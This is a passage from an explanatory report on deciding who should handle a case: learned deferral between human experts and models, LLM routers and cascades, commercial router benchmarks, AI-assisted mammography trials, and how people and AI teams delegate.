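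Bary and colleagues compared their method with trained routers on CIFAR-10H, which adds people's answers to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, which was paired with simulated experts. They used three networks for each dataset.

| | Conformal method | Best trained router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 99.2% to 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Photographs deferred | 49% to 64% | 100% |
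| Labels per expert, photographs | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Accuracy on skin lesions | 89.6% to 90.8% | 89.2% to 90.2% |
| Skin lesions deferred | 32% to 39% | 7% to 15% |
| Labels per expert, skin lesions | 840 | 8,000 |

On photographs, the conformal method was slightly less accurate than the trained router but left about half of the work to the model. On skin lesions, the two were about equally accurate, and the trained router needed much less of the experts' time, partly because its classifier had 50 more rounds of training. The conformal method took seconds to set up instead of ten minutes or more, and it lets an office add or remove reviewers without retraining.

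The researchers also estimated how many labels a trained router would need to beat their method on photographs. A router trained from scratch would need at least 17,000 per expert, which is the basis for their claim to save up to 91% of the labels. If the router starts from an existing model, as the conformal method does, the minimum is about 11,000 and the saving is 87%.

The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same right answer. If B can recognize flood damage in a house but not on a farm, the method will average B's accuracy across the two. A trained router could learn the difference from the claim's details, so it is probably the better choice for an office with thousands of past decisions from a stable team. A small office, or one with high staff turnover, would do better to start with the conformal method.

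### The reliance on simulated experts

Many of the experts in these experiments are programs written to make errors at chosen rates, because few public data sets contain several people's answers to the same questions. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert that recognized some of the ten CIFAR-10 categories perfectly and guessed at the rest, and later papers have often used similar simulated experts.

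CIFAR-10H contains real answers from 2,571 online workers, who each labeled 200 of the 10,000 images and were right 94.9% of the time on average, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). Each worker saw only 2% of the images, so researchers have to combine many people's answers to construct the experts these methods need. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides the answers into three groups, each representing an expert, and uses a random answer from the group as that expert's decision. It then adds errors so that each expert knows only four of the ten categories well. Bary and colleagues needed answers for another 50,000 images to train the routers they compared with their own, so they generated these answers from the workers' typical mistakes.

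Simulated experts tend to make a router's task easier. If an expert's errors depend only on the category, a router that recognizes the category can predict them. Alves and colleagues simulated more realistic analysts, whose errors depend on many details of the application and on the first model's score, but the router could learn from these details too. Real reviewers also get tired, talk to colleagues and remember earlier claimants. The simulations are good evidence that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but a real office will probably gain less.

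### When the human knows something the router does not

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine how much information a router needs about the people it can send cases to. They assume that the human and the model are both well calibrated on average within some grouping of the cases, and that the router compares its estimate of the human's accuracy with the model's confidence. They prove that such a router minimizes errors only if its own grouping of the cases is fine enough to separate those where the human is better from those where the model is better.

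Good calibration is therefore not enough. Suppose that of 200 unusual claims, 100 are simple and 100 are tangled. The model gets 70% of the simple ones and 50% of the tangled ones right, while a reviewer gets 65% of each kind right. A router that treats all unusual claims as one group correctly estimates the reviewer's accuracy at 65% and the model's at 60%, so it sends all 200 to the reviewer, who gets 130 right. A router that separated the two kinds would leave the simple claims with the model, send the tangled ones to the reviewer, and get 135 right.

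In this example, giving the router the model's confidence on each claim would solve the problem, because the confidence is higher on the simple claims. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend always giving the router the model's confidence. Madras and colleagues did so in 2017, but most later systems estimate the human's accuracy from the case alone.

Such a fix doesn't work when the difference depends on information that only the human has. For example, the claims in a group may look identical in the file, but the reviewer may know the repair firm in half of them.

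| | Reviewer right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer knows the firm | 95% | 75% |
| Reviewer does not know the firm | 50% | 75% |

The router has no information about which row a claim belongs to, so it can only compare the reviewer's average accuracy, 72.5%, with the model's, 75%. It therefore sends every claim to the model, and the office gets 75% right. If the router had information about which firms the reviewer knows, it would send the reviewer half of the claims, and the office would get 85% right. Without that information, more data would only make the estimate of the reviewer's average more precise.

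Hidden information causes a loss only when it changes who is better. If the reviewer were right 80% of the time even without knowing the firm, the router would correctly send every claim to the reviewer.

An ideal model would make the best possible use of everything in the case file, so a human could beat it only by knowing something that isn't in the file. The router doesn't have that information either, which is a difficulty for the theory of deferral. Real models are not ideal, and a human can also beat them by using the same file better. But as models improve, information outside the file will probably account for more of the human advantage, and routing based on the file alone will capture less of it.

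Nalisnick and colleagues also suggest that a router that knew precisely where the human is better might make the human unnecessary, which seems too strong. To apply the optimal rule, the router only needs to know who is more likely to be right. An office manager, for example, can know that B is good at marine claims without knowing anything about ships. The result on delegation is also purely mathematical, and the researchers did not test it on human decisions.

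One remedy is to combine the two answers instead of delegating. Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues proposed the following formula:

P(answer | both) is proportional to P(human says this | answer) × P(answer | model)

Suppose a reviewer judges both valid and invalid claims correctly 72.5% of the time. The reviewer wants to reject a claim, and the model gives a 60% chance that it is valid. The weights are 0.275 × 0.6 = 0.165 for paying and 0.725 × 0.4 = 0.29 for rejecting, so the office should reject the claim. If the model instead gave a 90% chance, the weights would be 0.248 and 0.073, and the office should pay.

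The formula assumes that the human and the model make independent errors, which is more plausible when they rely on different information. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by varying how well calibrated the model was. When real people and the model used the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined answers, because the formula counted the shared evidence twice. The best-calibrated version gave the best results when a simulated human knew only a patient's age and sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the model had only the image. Combining answers therefore suits cases where the human and the model have different information, which is where delegation struggles, but it requires a human to look at every case.

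A remedy that takes less work is to give the router the hidden information. The office could first run the test by Alur and colleagues to find out whether reviewers know anything useful that isn't in the file. If they do, a reviewer could glance at each claim and say whether she knows the repair firm, which would take seconds and bring the office close to 85%. Asking about the firm would be better than asking how confident she is, since doctors in the earlier experiment were nearly as confident on the cases they got wrong.

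## Routing questions among AI models

AI models have no working hours, so a router choosing among them mainly weighs accuracy against price. Suppose the insurance office also lets AI models answer customers' questions. A cheap model costs 1 cent per question and is right 70% of the time, while a strong one costs 21 cents and is right 90% of the time. The office wants accuracy close to 90% without paying 21 cents for questions the cheap model can answer correctly.

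### Choosing before or after an answer

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In the first, software predicts from the question which model will answer it well, and only that model answers. In the second, called a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a stronger model if the answer looks weak. Signs of weakness include low confidence, low token probabilities, and a poor score from a separate checking model. Many real systems combine the two.

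A cascade's accuracy depends on how well its check separates the cheap model's wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose the cheap model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the check flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The cascade then sends 18 + 7 = 25 questions to the strong model. If the strong model gets 20 of those right, the cascade gets 63 + 20 = 83 right, at an average cost of about 6 cents per question. If the check flagged 25 answers at random, the cascade would get only 75 right at the same cost. Sending a random 25 questions straight to the strong model would be just as accurate and cost slightly less, because the office wouldn't pay for 25 cheap answers that it discards.

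Cascades therefore need models whose confidence after answering is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This was true of the web-searching agents described earlier, but not of most of the coding agents. Customers also wait longer when two models answer in turn. Choosing a model based on the question alone avoids both problems, but it requires good predictions of how well each model will answer.

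### The scoring rule and the simplest router

Most routers of the first kind give each model a score and choose the highest. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, write it as:

Score = predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

The weight λ is how much accuracy the office will give up to save a dollar. If a right answer is worth $2, λ is 0.5. When the cheap model has a 95% chance of being right and the strong one 97%, their scores are 0.945 and 0.865, so the office sends the question to the cheap model. When the chances are 40% and 75%, the scores are 0.395 and 0.645, so it sends the question to the strong model. This is the deferral rule from the previous section, with a model's price in place of a reviewer's fee.

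The router also has to predict the cost, because customers pay by the token and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, uses each model's median answer length on past questions to estimate the length of a new one.

The simplest way to predict a model's accuracy on a new question is k-nearest neighbors, which checks how the model did on similar past questions. Software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. It then finds perhaps the 100 past questions most similar to the new one and counts how many each model got right. If the cheap model got 88 right and the strong one 93, their scores are 0.875 and 0.825, so the cheap model answers. The method needs no training, only a record of past results.

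### The routing plateau

More elaborate methods have barely improved on nearest neighbors. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same data and up to six embeddings for each. The first comparison measured only how often the chosen model was right, ignoring cost. The table gives averages over the embeddings.

| Benchmark | Models to choose from | Nearest neighbors | Best method | Spread of the top five | Oracle router's lead |
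|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 0.04 points | 11 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.07 points | 14 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 0.52 points | 30 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0.23 points | 13 points |
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.8% | 86.9% | 0.21 points | 11 points |

None of the tested differences between the top five methods was statistically significant. The leading methods were also nearly tied when the score included cost. The oracle router, which is told in advance which models will be right, beat even the best single combination of method and embedding by 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark.

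Lack of training data explains little of this gap. Lu and colleagues raised the number of training questions for Nine-by-30k from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger network to read the questions, and trained that network specifically for routing. Together, these changes improved eight routers by 1.24 points on average and left them 13.3 points behind the oracle router. Each change added less than half a point. Nearest neighbors, with the extra data and the larger network but without the routing-specific training, was as accurate as the average of the eight.

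### What routers learn

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, and little about which will get a particular question right. They examined 12 routers on hard questions, which at most three models could answer, or at most 30% of the models in larger pools. The routers chose the generally strongest models about as often on these questions as on the rest, even though the right answers to hard questions came from a much wider range of models.

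Some pairs of routers chose different models on up to 70% of questions, yet the accuracy of two routers typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Within a pair, each router got roughly the same number of questions right that the other got wrong. This is what one would expect if the routers chose almost arbitrarily among similarly strong models.

Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the oracle router's lead. This is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it seems, because hard questions are by definition those that few models can answer. A router that ignored the question when choosing a model would also lose most of its points on them.

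If a question's wording reveals too little, a router may need other information. Lu and colleagues suggest giving it the beginning of a model's answer. Varshney and colleagues predict success from internal activations, as described earlier, but take them from a separate open model that processes the question. Their method therefore also works for closed models. Across 11 large models, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for nearest neighbors on embeddings. In the best of several results, the router closed 46% of the gap between the strongest single model and the oracle router, much more than the plateau would suggest.

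Routing is harder when the questions are of an unfamiliar kind. Torti and colleagues removed one kind of task at a time from the training data and tested routers on the missing kind. A nearest-neighbor router using ordinary embeddings averaged 0.662 on RouterBench, the same as always choosing the best single model, and 0.753 on SPROUT, slightly below the best single model's 0.758. When similar tasks are missing, most of a question's neighbors come from one other kind of task that resembles it in topic or format, and results on that task are a poor guide to which model to choose. Replacing the embeddings with activations from Qwen2.5-7B raised the scores to 0.701 on RouterBench and 0.773 on SPROUT, so activations seem to contain useful information that ordinary embeddings lack.

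### Six commercial routers

Companies already sell routers or build them into their platforms. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, October 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings. The researchers sent each router 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, on subjects including coding, mathematics, office work and general knowledge. They recorded which model the router chose for each question, then ran that model themselves so that every answer had the same conditions and prices.

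The researchers compared each router with a random choice between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They set the chance of choosing Opus so that the random choice cost the same on average as the router. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less.

| Router | Settings | Accuracy compared with the random choice |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 points |
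| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 and −1.8 points |
| Azure Model Router | 2 | −2.2 and −8.4 points |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 points |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 and −8.8 points |
| OrcaRouter | 1 | −10.5 points |

No setting beat the random choice. The vLLM router fell short by less than the margin of error, and it had the advantage of using the researchers' own training data. OrcaRouter spread the questions over 96 models and got 71.0% right, while the random choice got about 81.5% right at the same cost.

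All six researchers work at Fastino Labs and present their own router in the same paper, so the company may have an interest in making other routers look weak. This is less of a worry because their router also scored below the random choice, by 0.2 to 0.7 points depending on the budget.

A better reason for caution is that the researchers picked the two models after testing 26, and an office choosing in advance would not have had those results. Some of the routers also did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Wang and colleagues compared each router only with models available to it, using two OpenAI models where necessary, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of the random choice. The routers were also not all designed for the same job. OpenRouter's chooses models that are popular for a type of task, and vLLM's is designed only for accuracy. The test is good evidence that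 these routers add little on questions of this kind, but it can't show how they perform on a company's own traffic.

Much of the loss seems to come from having too many models to choose from. Wang and colleagues calculated how well a router could do if it knew the true difficulty of every question and sent harder ones to stronger models. Even then, two well-chosen models were never more than 1 point behind the best larger selection. The study also found little specialization among the 26 models, so matching models to subjects could add little.

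### Which questions to escalate

Sending the hardest questions to the strong model often wastes money, though it seems natural. We can see why by applying the Rasch model to systems F and G from earlier, which have abilities of 1.9 and 3.9.

| Difficulty of the question | F succeeds | G succeeds | Gain from using G |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 99.7% | 2 points |
| 0 | 87% | 98% | 11 points |
| 2.9 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
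| 5 | 4% | 25% | 21 points |
| 8 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1 point |

Sending a question to the stronger model helps most when its difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, because both models succeed on very easy questions and fail on very hard ones. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real results when they let a small OpenAI model pass a fifth of its questions to Opus 5. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the small model passed along moderately hard questions, from the 60th to the 80th percentile of difficulty, than when it passed along the hardest fifth. The result held on three of four other datasets.

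The researchers nevertheless think routers should send the hardest questions to the strong model, because users would want it to try. They call this a judgment that others may reject. The standard rule makes more sense for an office that counts right answers. A question that both models will probably fail is a good one to send to a person.

An answer twice as long costs about twice as much but still counts as only one right answer, so a router can save money by using the strong model mainly for questions with short answers. When Wang and colleagues sent the strong model the fifth of questions with the shortest answers, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than when they sent it the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the cost. They call this "accuracy hacking". It is a good use of the budget if all questions matter equally, but it becomes a problem when questions that need long answers, such as how a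 policy applies to a complicated loss, matter more to the customer.

### Routers that stop routing

A router that learns only the models' overall strength can send every question to the same model. Suppose the office's router predicts that the strong model is 18 to 22 points more likely to be right on every question, close to the true average of 20, and that the strong model costs 20 cents more per question. The router then sends every question to the cheap model if a right answer is worth less than about 91 cents, and to the strong model if it is worth more than about $1.11. As the budget grows, the router therefore switches almost at once from the cheapest model to the most expensive. A perfect router would never send more than 30% of questions to the strong model, because the cheap model is right on the other 70%.

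According to Lu and colleagues, Guannan Lai and Han-Jia Ye found that trained routers tend to settle on a few preferred models, which researchers call routing collapse. The plateau study's results also show signs of it. On RouterBench, IRT-Router scored exactly 80.27% with four of the six embeddings, and TagRouter got the same score with three. The most likely explanation is that both methods sent every question to the same model in those cases. If so, the best method's average of 80.39% was only about 0.1 percentage points better than not routing at all.

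A router can also end up sending almost every question to the cheapest model if it learns only the most common label in its training data. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026), Garg and Sagtani showed this with four of Google's Gemma 4 models. They labeled each question with the smallest model that answered it well, then trained three routers to predict the label for general instructions. For 79.3% of the questions that at least one model could answer, the label was the smallest of the four. All three routers learned to choose that model almost every time and were right about 79% of the time. A router trained on random numbers instead of information about the questions did equally well.

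On medical exam questions, the router's share of correct choices fell from 78.7% to 39.2%. It kept choosing the smallest model, which suits few of these questions. The 39.2% appears to be how often the router picked the right model, not how often customers would get a right answer, but Garg and Sagtani compare it with the largest model's 83.3% accuracy. It is fairer to compare that 83.3% with the smallest model's accuracy of 42.9%, which still means a loss of about 40 points.

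Garg and Sagtani also trained a version that gave rare labels more weight. This version did sometimes choose the larger models, and they conclude that the task is learnable. But its accuracy, averaged over the four labels, was only 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Predicting each model's chance of success separately and then applying the scoring rule seems safer, because the router then accounts for how much a wrong choice would reduce accuracy.

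### How much of the oracle router's lead is real

Some of the oracle router's lead comes from lucky guesses that no real router could predict. If nine models guess independently at a question with four possible answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be right, and the oracle router gets credit for choosing it. Larger pools produce more lucky guesses, which may be one reason the lead was greatest on EmbedLLM, with its 112 models.

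Lu and colleagues checked for luck by collecting ten answers from each model on the Nine-by-30k test questions and counting a model as right only if most of its answers were. The oracle router's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of its lead over the best router. But they did not rescore the best router this way, and the check misses some kinds of luck. A model that always makes the same guess will be consistently right on some questions it doesn't understand. The check also gives the oracle router full credit for choosing a model that is right only seven times out of ten.

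Grading can also inflate the oracle router's lead. On Nine-by-30k, the oracle router was 6.5 points ahead of the best router in mathematics, where software can check whether two answers are equal. It was 15.6 points ahead in reading and general question answering, where many scores depend on how closely the wording matches a reference answer. Some of the second gap may come from models losing points for right answers that were worded differently from the reference. Collecting ten answers from the same model would not reveal this problem, since the model's style would stay the same.

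Grading errors can also hide a real benefit. Garg and Sagtani had a Gemma model judge the answers and compared its verdicts with the official answers to multiple-choice questions. On a general knowledge exam, the largest model led the smallest by 15.9 points according to the judge's scores, but by 28.9 according to the official answers. On the medical exam, the judge's scores overstated the lead, at 50.7 points instead of 40.4. A length limit also cut off many answers, including 65% of those on the general knowledge exam.

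Such errors can even make models appear specialized when they aren't. The judge gave a large Llama model 81.0% on the general knowledge exam and the largest Gemma model 58.3%, so a router trained on those scores would send knowledge questions to the Llama model. But the Gemma model got 82.1% when graded against the official answers.

Closing the oracle router's lead is therefore a poor goal. The repeated answers removed 7% of that lead, but luck and grading probably account for more than that, so a router could be close to the best possible and still appear far behind.

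### Baselines a router should beat

Simple alternatives are a more useful standard, and each one tests something different.

| Baseline | What beating it would establish |
|---|---|
| The best single model the budget allows | Using several models is worthwhile |
| A random choice between two good models at the same average cost | The router spends money on the right questions |
| One fixed model for each kind of question | The router can tell apart questions of the same kind |
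| Nearest neighbors | A more complex method is worth the trouble |

If the office's budget is 6 cents per question, it should send a randomly chosen (6 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 25% of questions to the strong model, which gives an accuracy of 75%. A router that costs 6 cents and gets 74% right is worse than this random choice, even though it beats the cheap model by 4 points. The office should choose the two models using earlier questions and compare them with the router on new ones, so that the baseline doesn't benefit from hindsight.

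Torti and colleagues' results are a good reason to test routers on unfamiliar kinds of question as well. Assigning a fixed model to each kind of question and using nearest neighbors both worked well on familiar tasks, so a router can score well just by recognizing where a question came from. That ability may help little after the company's products change.

The test also has to be large. With 800 questions, most margins of error in the commercial test were about 2 points either way. Reducing them to half a point would take about 13,000 questions. An office without a test of that size can't tell whether a router is half a point better than a single well-chosen model, and the single model is easier to maintain.

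## Who should apply the routing rule: a fixed procedure, a person or the team

The office can write the routing rule into its software, let whoever is handling a claim decide whether to pass it on, or have several people or models discuss the claim and decide whose judgment to follow. The best evidence on fixed rules comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers have tested one on more than 50,000 women.

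### A fixed rule in breast cancer screening

Many screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce and most mammograms show no sign of cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select the mammograms that need a second reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Springer Medicine reports that the radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, the program's marks on the image.

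The software never decided a case alone. It reserved the second reader for the cases where cancer was most likely, because a second reading helps most there, much as the office reserves reviewer A for the claims where A's lead is largest.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, adding the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

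| | AI-supported screening | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

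Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether the interval cancer rate would stay less than 20% above the usual rate. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new system passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases.

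Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI-supported group. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening. Of these, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. Others would probably have been found at the next screening. The rise in sensitivity therefore somewhat overstates the benefit to patients.

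The trial also can't separate the effects of the routing rule from those of the marks on the images, because the AI-supported group had both. Removing second readers can't by itself find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks, while the savings probably came from the rule. The rule alone might miss some cancers, and the marks may have made up for this.

A fixed rule can also route cases differently after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one program gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. An update like this changes who gets a second reader. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are the hardest to find, so more than half of them would get only one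 reader under the Swedish rule.

### Radiologists who chose for themselves

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large but supports weaker conclusions because it was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI support. If at least one did, the woman was counted in the AI group.

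The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, or 6.7 and 5.7 after statistical adjustment. The adjustment changed the recall rates more. The AI group had more recalls than the other group before adjustment (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000) but slightly fewer after it (37.4 versus 38.3).

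The study needed such a large adjustment because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read all the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms. They switched mostly for practical reasons, rather than because of who or what would read a mammogram best. For example, the old software could enlarge all four images at once, and annotations transferred poorly between the two viewers at the meetings where radiologists discussed suspicious cases.

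Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists involved and for whether the software had tagged the mammogram as normal. They also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should show no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% (95% interval −9.9% to 11.6%), which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a leftover bias two-thirds as large as the reported 17.6% improvement. The study also had no data yet on interval cancers. It is useful evidence that AI support can work across many clinics and types of equipment, but the Swedish trial gives a more reliable estimate of the benefit.

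PRAIM also shows how radiologists respond when software points them to some cases and away from others. The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody yet knows how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

The "normal" tags may have made radiologists less careful. In the AI viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Among women whose mammograms were tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 in the AI group. The numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists' choices of viewer could explain some of the difference.

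Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged mammograms. The 20 cancers, out of 1,679 in the AI group, would have gone undetected, but the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the comparison group's, with 57% fewer mammograms to read. Neither study tried this full delegation to software on patients.

### People who take advice from an AI system

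Letting a person decide when to rely on an AI system often works badly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination usually outperformed people alone if they were better than the AI at the task, but it usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better.

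In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer before making their own decision. Someone in this position is a kind of router, who chooses on each case between the AI's judgment and their own. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, derive a condition for when it would be better to leave the person out:

[m / (1 − m)] / [h / (1 − h)] > w / r

Here m is the AI's chance of being right and h is the person's. The share w is how often the person ignores wrong advice when their own answer was right, and r is how often they ignore right advice when their own answer was wrong. The formula assumes the person is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is right.

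Suppose the AI is right 77% of the time and the person 71.7%. The left side is then 1.32. If the person ignores 60% of the harmful advice and 50% of the helpful advice, the right side is 1.2 and the pair would be right 76.0% of the time, so the AI would do better alone. If the person ignored 80% of the harmful advice and still 50% of the helpful advice, the pair would be right 79.3% of the time.

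For reviewer A and the model on unusual claims, the left side of the formula is only 0.26, so A would have to reject helpful advice almost four times as often as harmful advice before the office would do better using the model alone. The formula fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, since a person who is better than the AI can benefit from its advice without being very selective.

### People who hand cases to an AI system

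Someone who delegates a case hands it over without seeing the other party's answer. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people delegate. In the study, 449 online workers sorted 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten possible answers for each. Some workers could pass any photograph to an image recognition network from Google. They knew that the network was right 77% of the time, and they earned 5 cents for every right answer, whether it was theirs or the network's.

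The researchers also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the network passed photographs to a person. It estimated the probability that each of its answers was right, and passed the photograph on when this was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The researchers calculated the result afterwards by pairing the network with each of 146 people who had classified all the photographs.

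| Who decides | Photographs right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Oracle router | 89.9% |

People gained so little from delegating that chance could explain the difference, and they would have done better to pass every photograph to the AI. When the AI delegated, it came within 3 points of the oracle router, and with all but three of the 146 people it did at least as well as it did alone.

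The workers were bad at choosing which photographs to delegate. They rarely delegated the easiest ones, and delegated more as photographs became somewhat harder. But once fewer than 70% of people could classify a photograph correctly, its difficulty no longer made a difference. Workers delegated about 19% of the photographs that 60% of people got right and about 17% of those that only 20% got right, so they kept more than four-fifths of the photographs they were most likely to get wrong.

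A second experiment with 453 people tested three possible reasons for this: people might not want to use the AI, might not know a good strategy, or might not know when they were likely to be wrong. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate unless their certainty was 4, and enforced this rule automatically for another group. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher with the advice and 2.7 points higher with enforcement than in a group with neither. Neither the advised group nor the group with enforcement was clearly better than the AI alone.

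People who received the advice delegated about as often as those under the enforced rule, so unwillingness to delegate was not the main problem. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know, which agrees with the earlier evidence on self-assessment. The workers did have some of this ability, though. On the photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time when least certain and 87% when most certain. But this was not enough, because a person also has to be unsure on the cases where the AI is better. Passing on a blurred photograph doesn't help if it confuses the AI too.

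Both the person and the AI system should be tested, and the one with the more accurate self-estimates should decide when to delegate. The network gave its answers an average probability of 76.9% and got 77 of 100 right, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. Most of the coding agents described earlier would do far worse with the same rule. Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a 99% chance of success on average but succeeded 22% of the time, so it would delegate almost nothing.

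Some systems of AI agents already delegate by self-assessment. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), three agents, specialized in reasoning, retrieval and coding respectively, handed over 218 of 700 tasks. Unlike the workers, they delegated more as tasks got harder, handing over 10.5% of easy tasks, 25.5% of medium ones and 41.5% of hard ones. In 83.5% of these handovers, the task went to a more accurate agent. But this figure leaves out tasks that an agent kept and should have handed over, which was the workers' main mistake. The retrieval and coding agents mostly sent reasoning and mathematics to the reasoning agent, and a fixed rule based on the type of task might have made much the same handovers.

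### Groups of people

A group can route a decision informally, by discussing it and giving more weight to whoever seems to know best. According to research summarized in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), human groups can match their best member if they know who that is and if members can show each other why an answer is right. Bryan Bonner and colleagues found in 2002 that groups matched their expert once they knew who it was. Groups without this information usually beat their average member but not their best.

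People don't always use such information well. Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues reported in 2015 that pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one person was clearly more accurate. The pairs kept doing this when the researchers told them about the difference and paid them for joint accuracy. They may have behaved differently from Bonner's groups because they were judging what they had seen, and it is hard to prove such judgments right.

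Groups may also follow whoever is most confident. Asher Koriat tested this strategy in 2012 by pairing the answers of people who had not conferred and taking the more confident answer each time. This did better than the more accurate person in each pair alone, except on questions that most people got wrong, where it did worse. An office where everyone believes the same myth about water damage would therefore get a wrong answer by following its most confident member.

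For insurance claims, being able to check an answer matters more than finding the person with the best reputation. If A notices that an invoice is dated before the storm, A can show this to everyone, and the group doesn't need to know that A is the expert. If A only suspects that the claimant is lying, the others have to decide how much to trust A. In the workshops described earlier, people agreed closely on who the experts were, but their agreement had little to do with accuracy.

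### Teams of AI models

Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams of language models can find and follow their own experts. In each team, four models first answered alone. They then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each model then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

Three of the tasks came from research on human groups. In two, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it information the others lacked. They used two small, older models for these tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The score adds up how far the team placed each item from its correct position, so lower is better.

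| | Moon | Sea | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 14.8 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Team that did not know who the expert was | 25.1 | 31.8 | 6.1 |
| Team that knew who the expert was | 25.4 | 30.6 | 4.6 |
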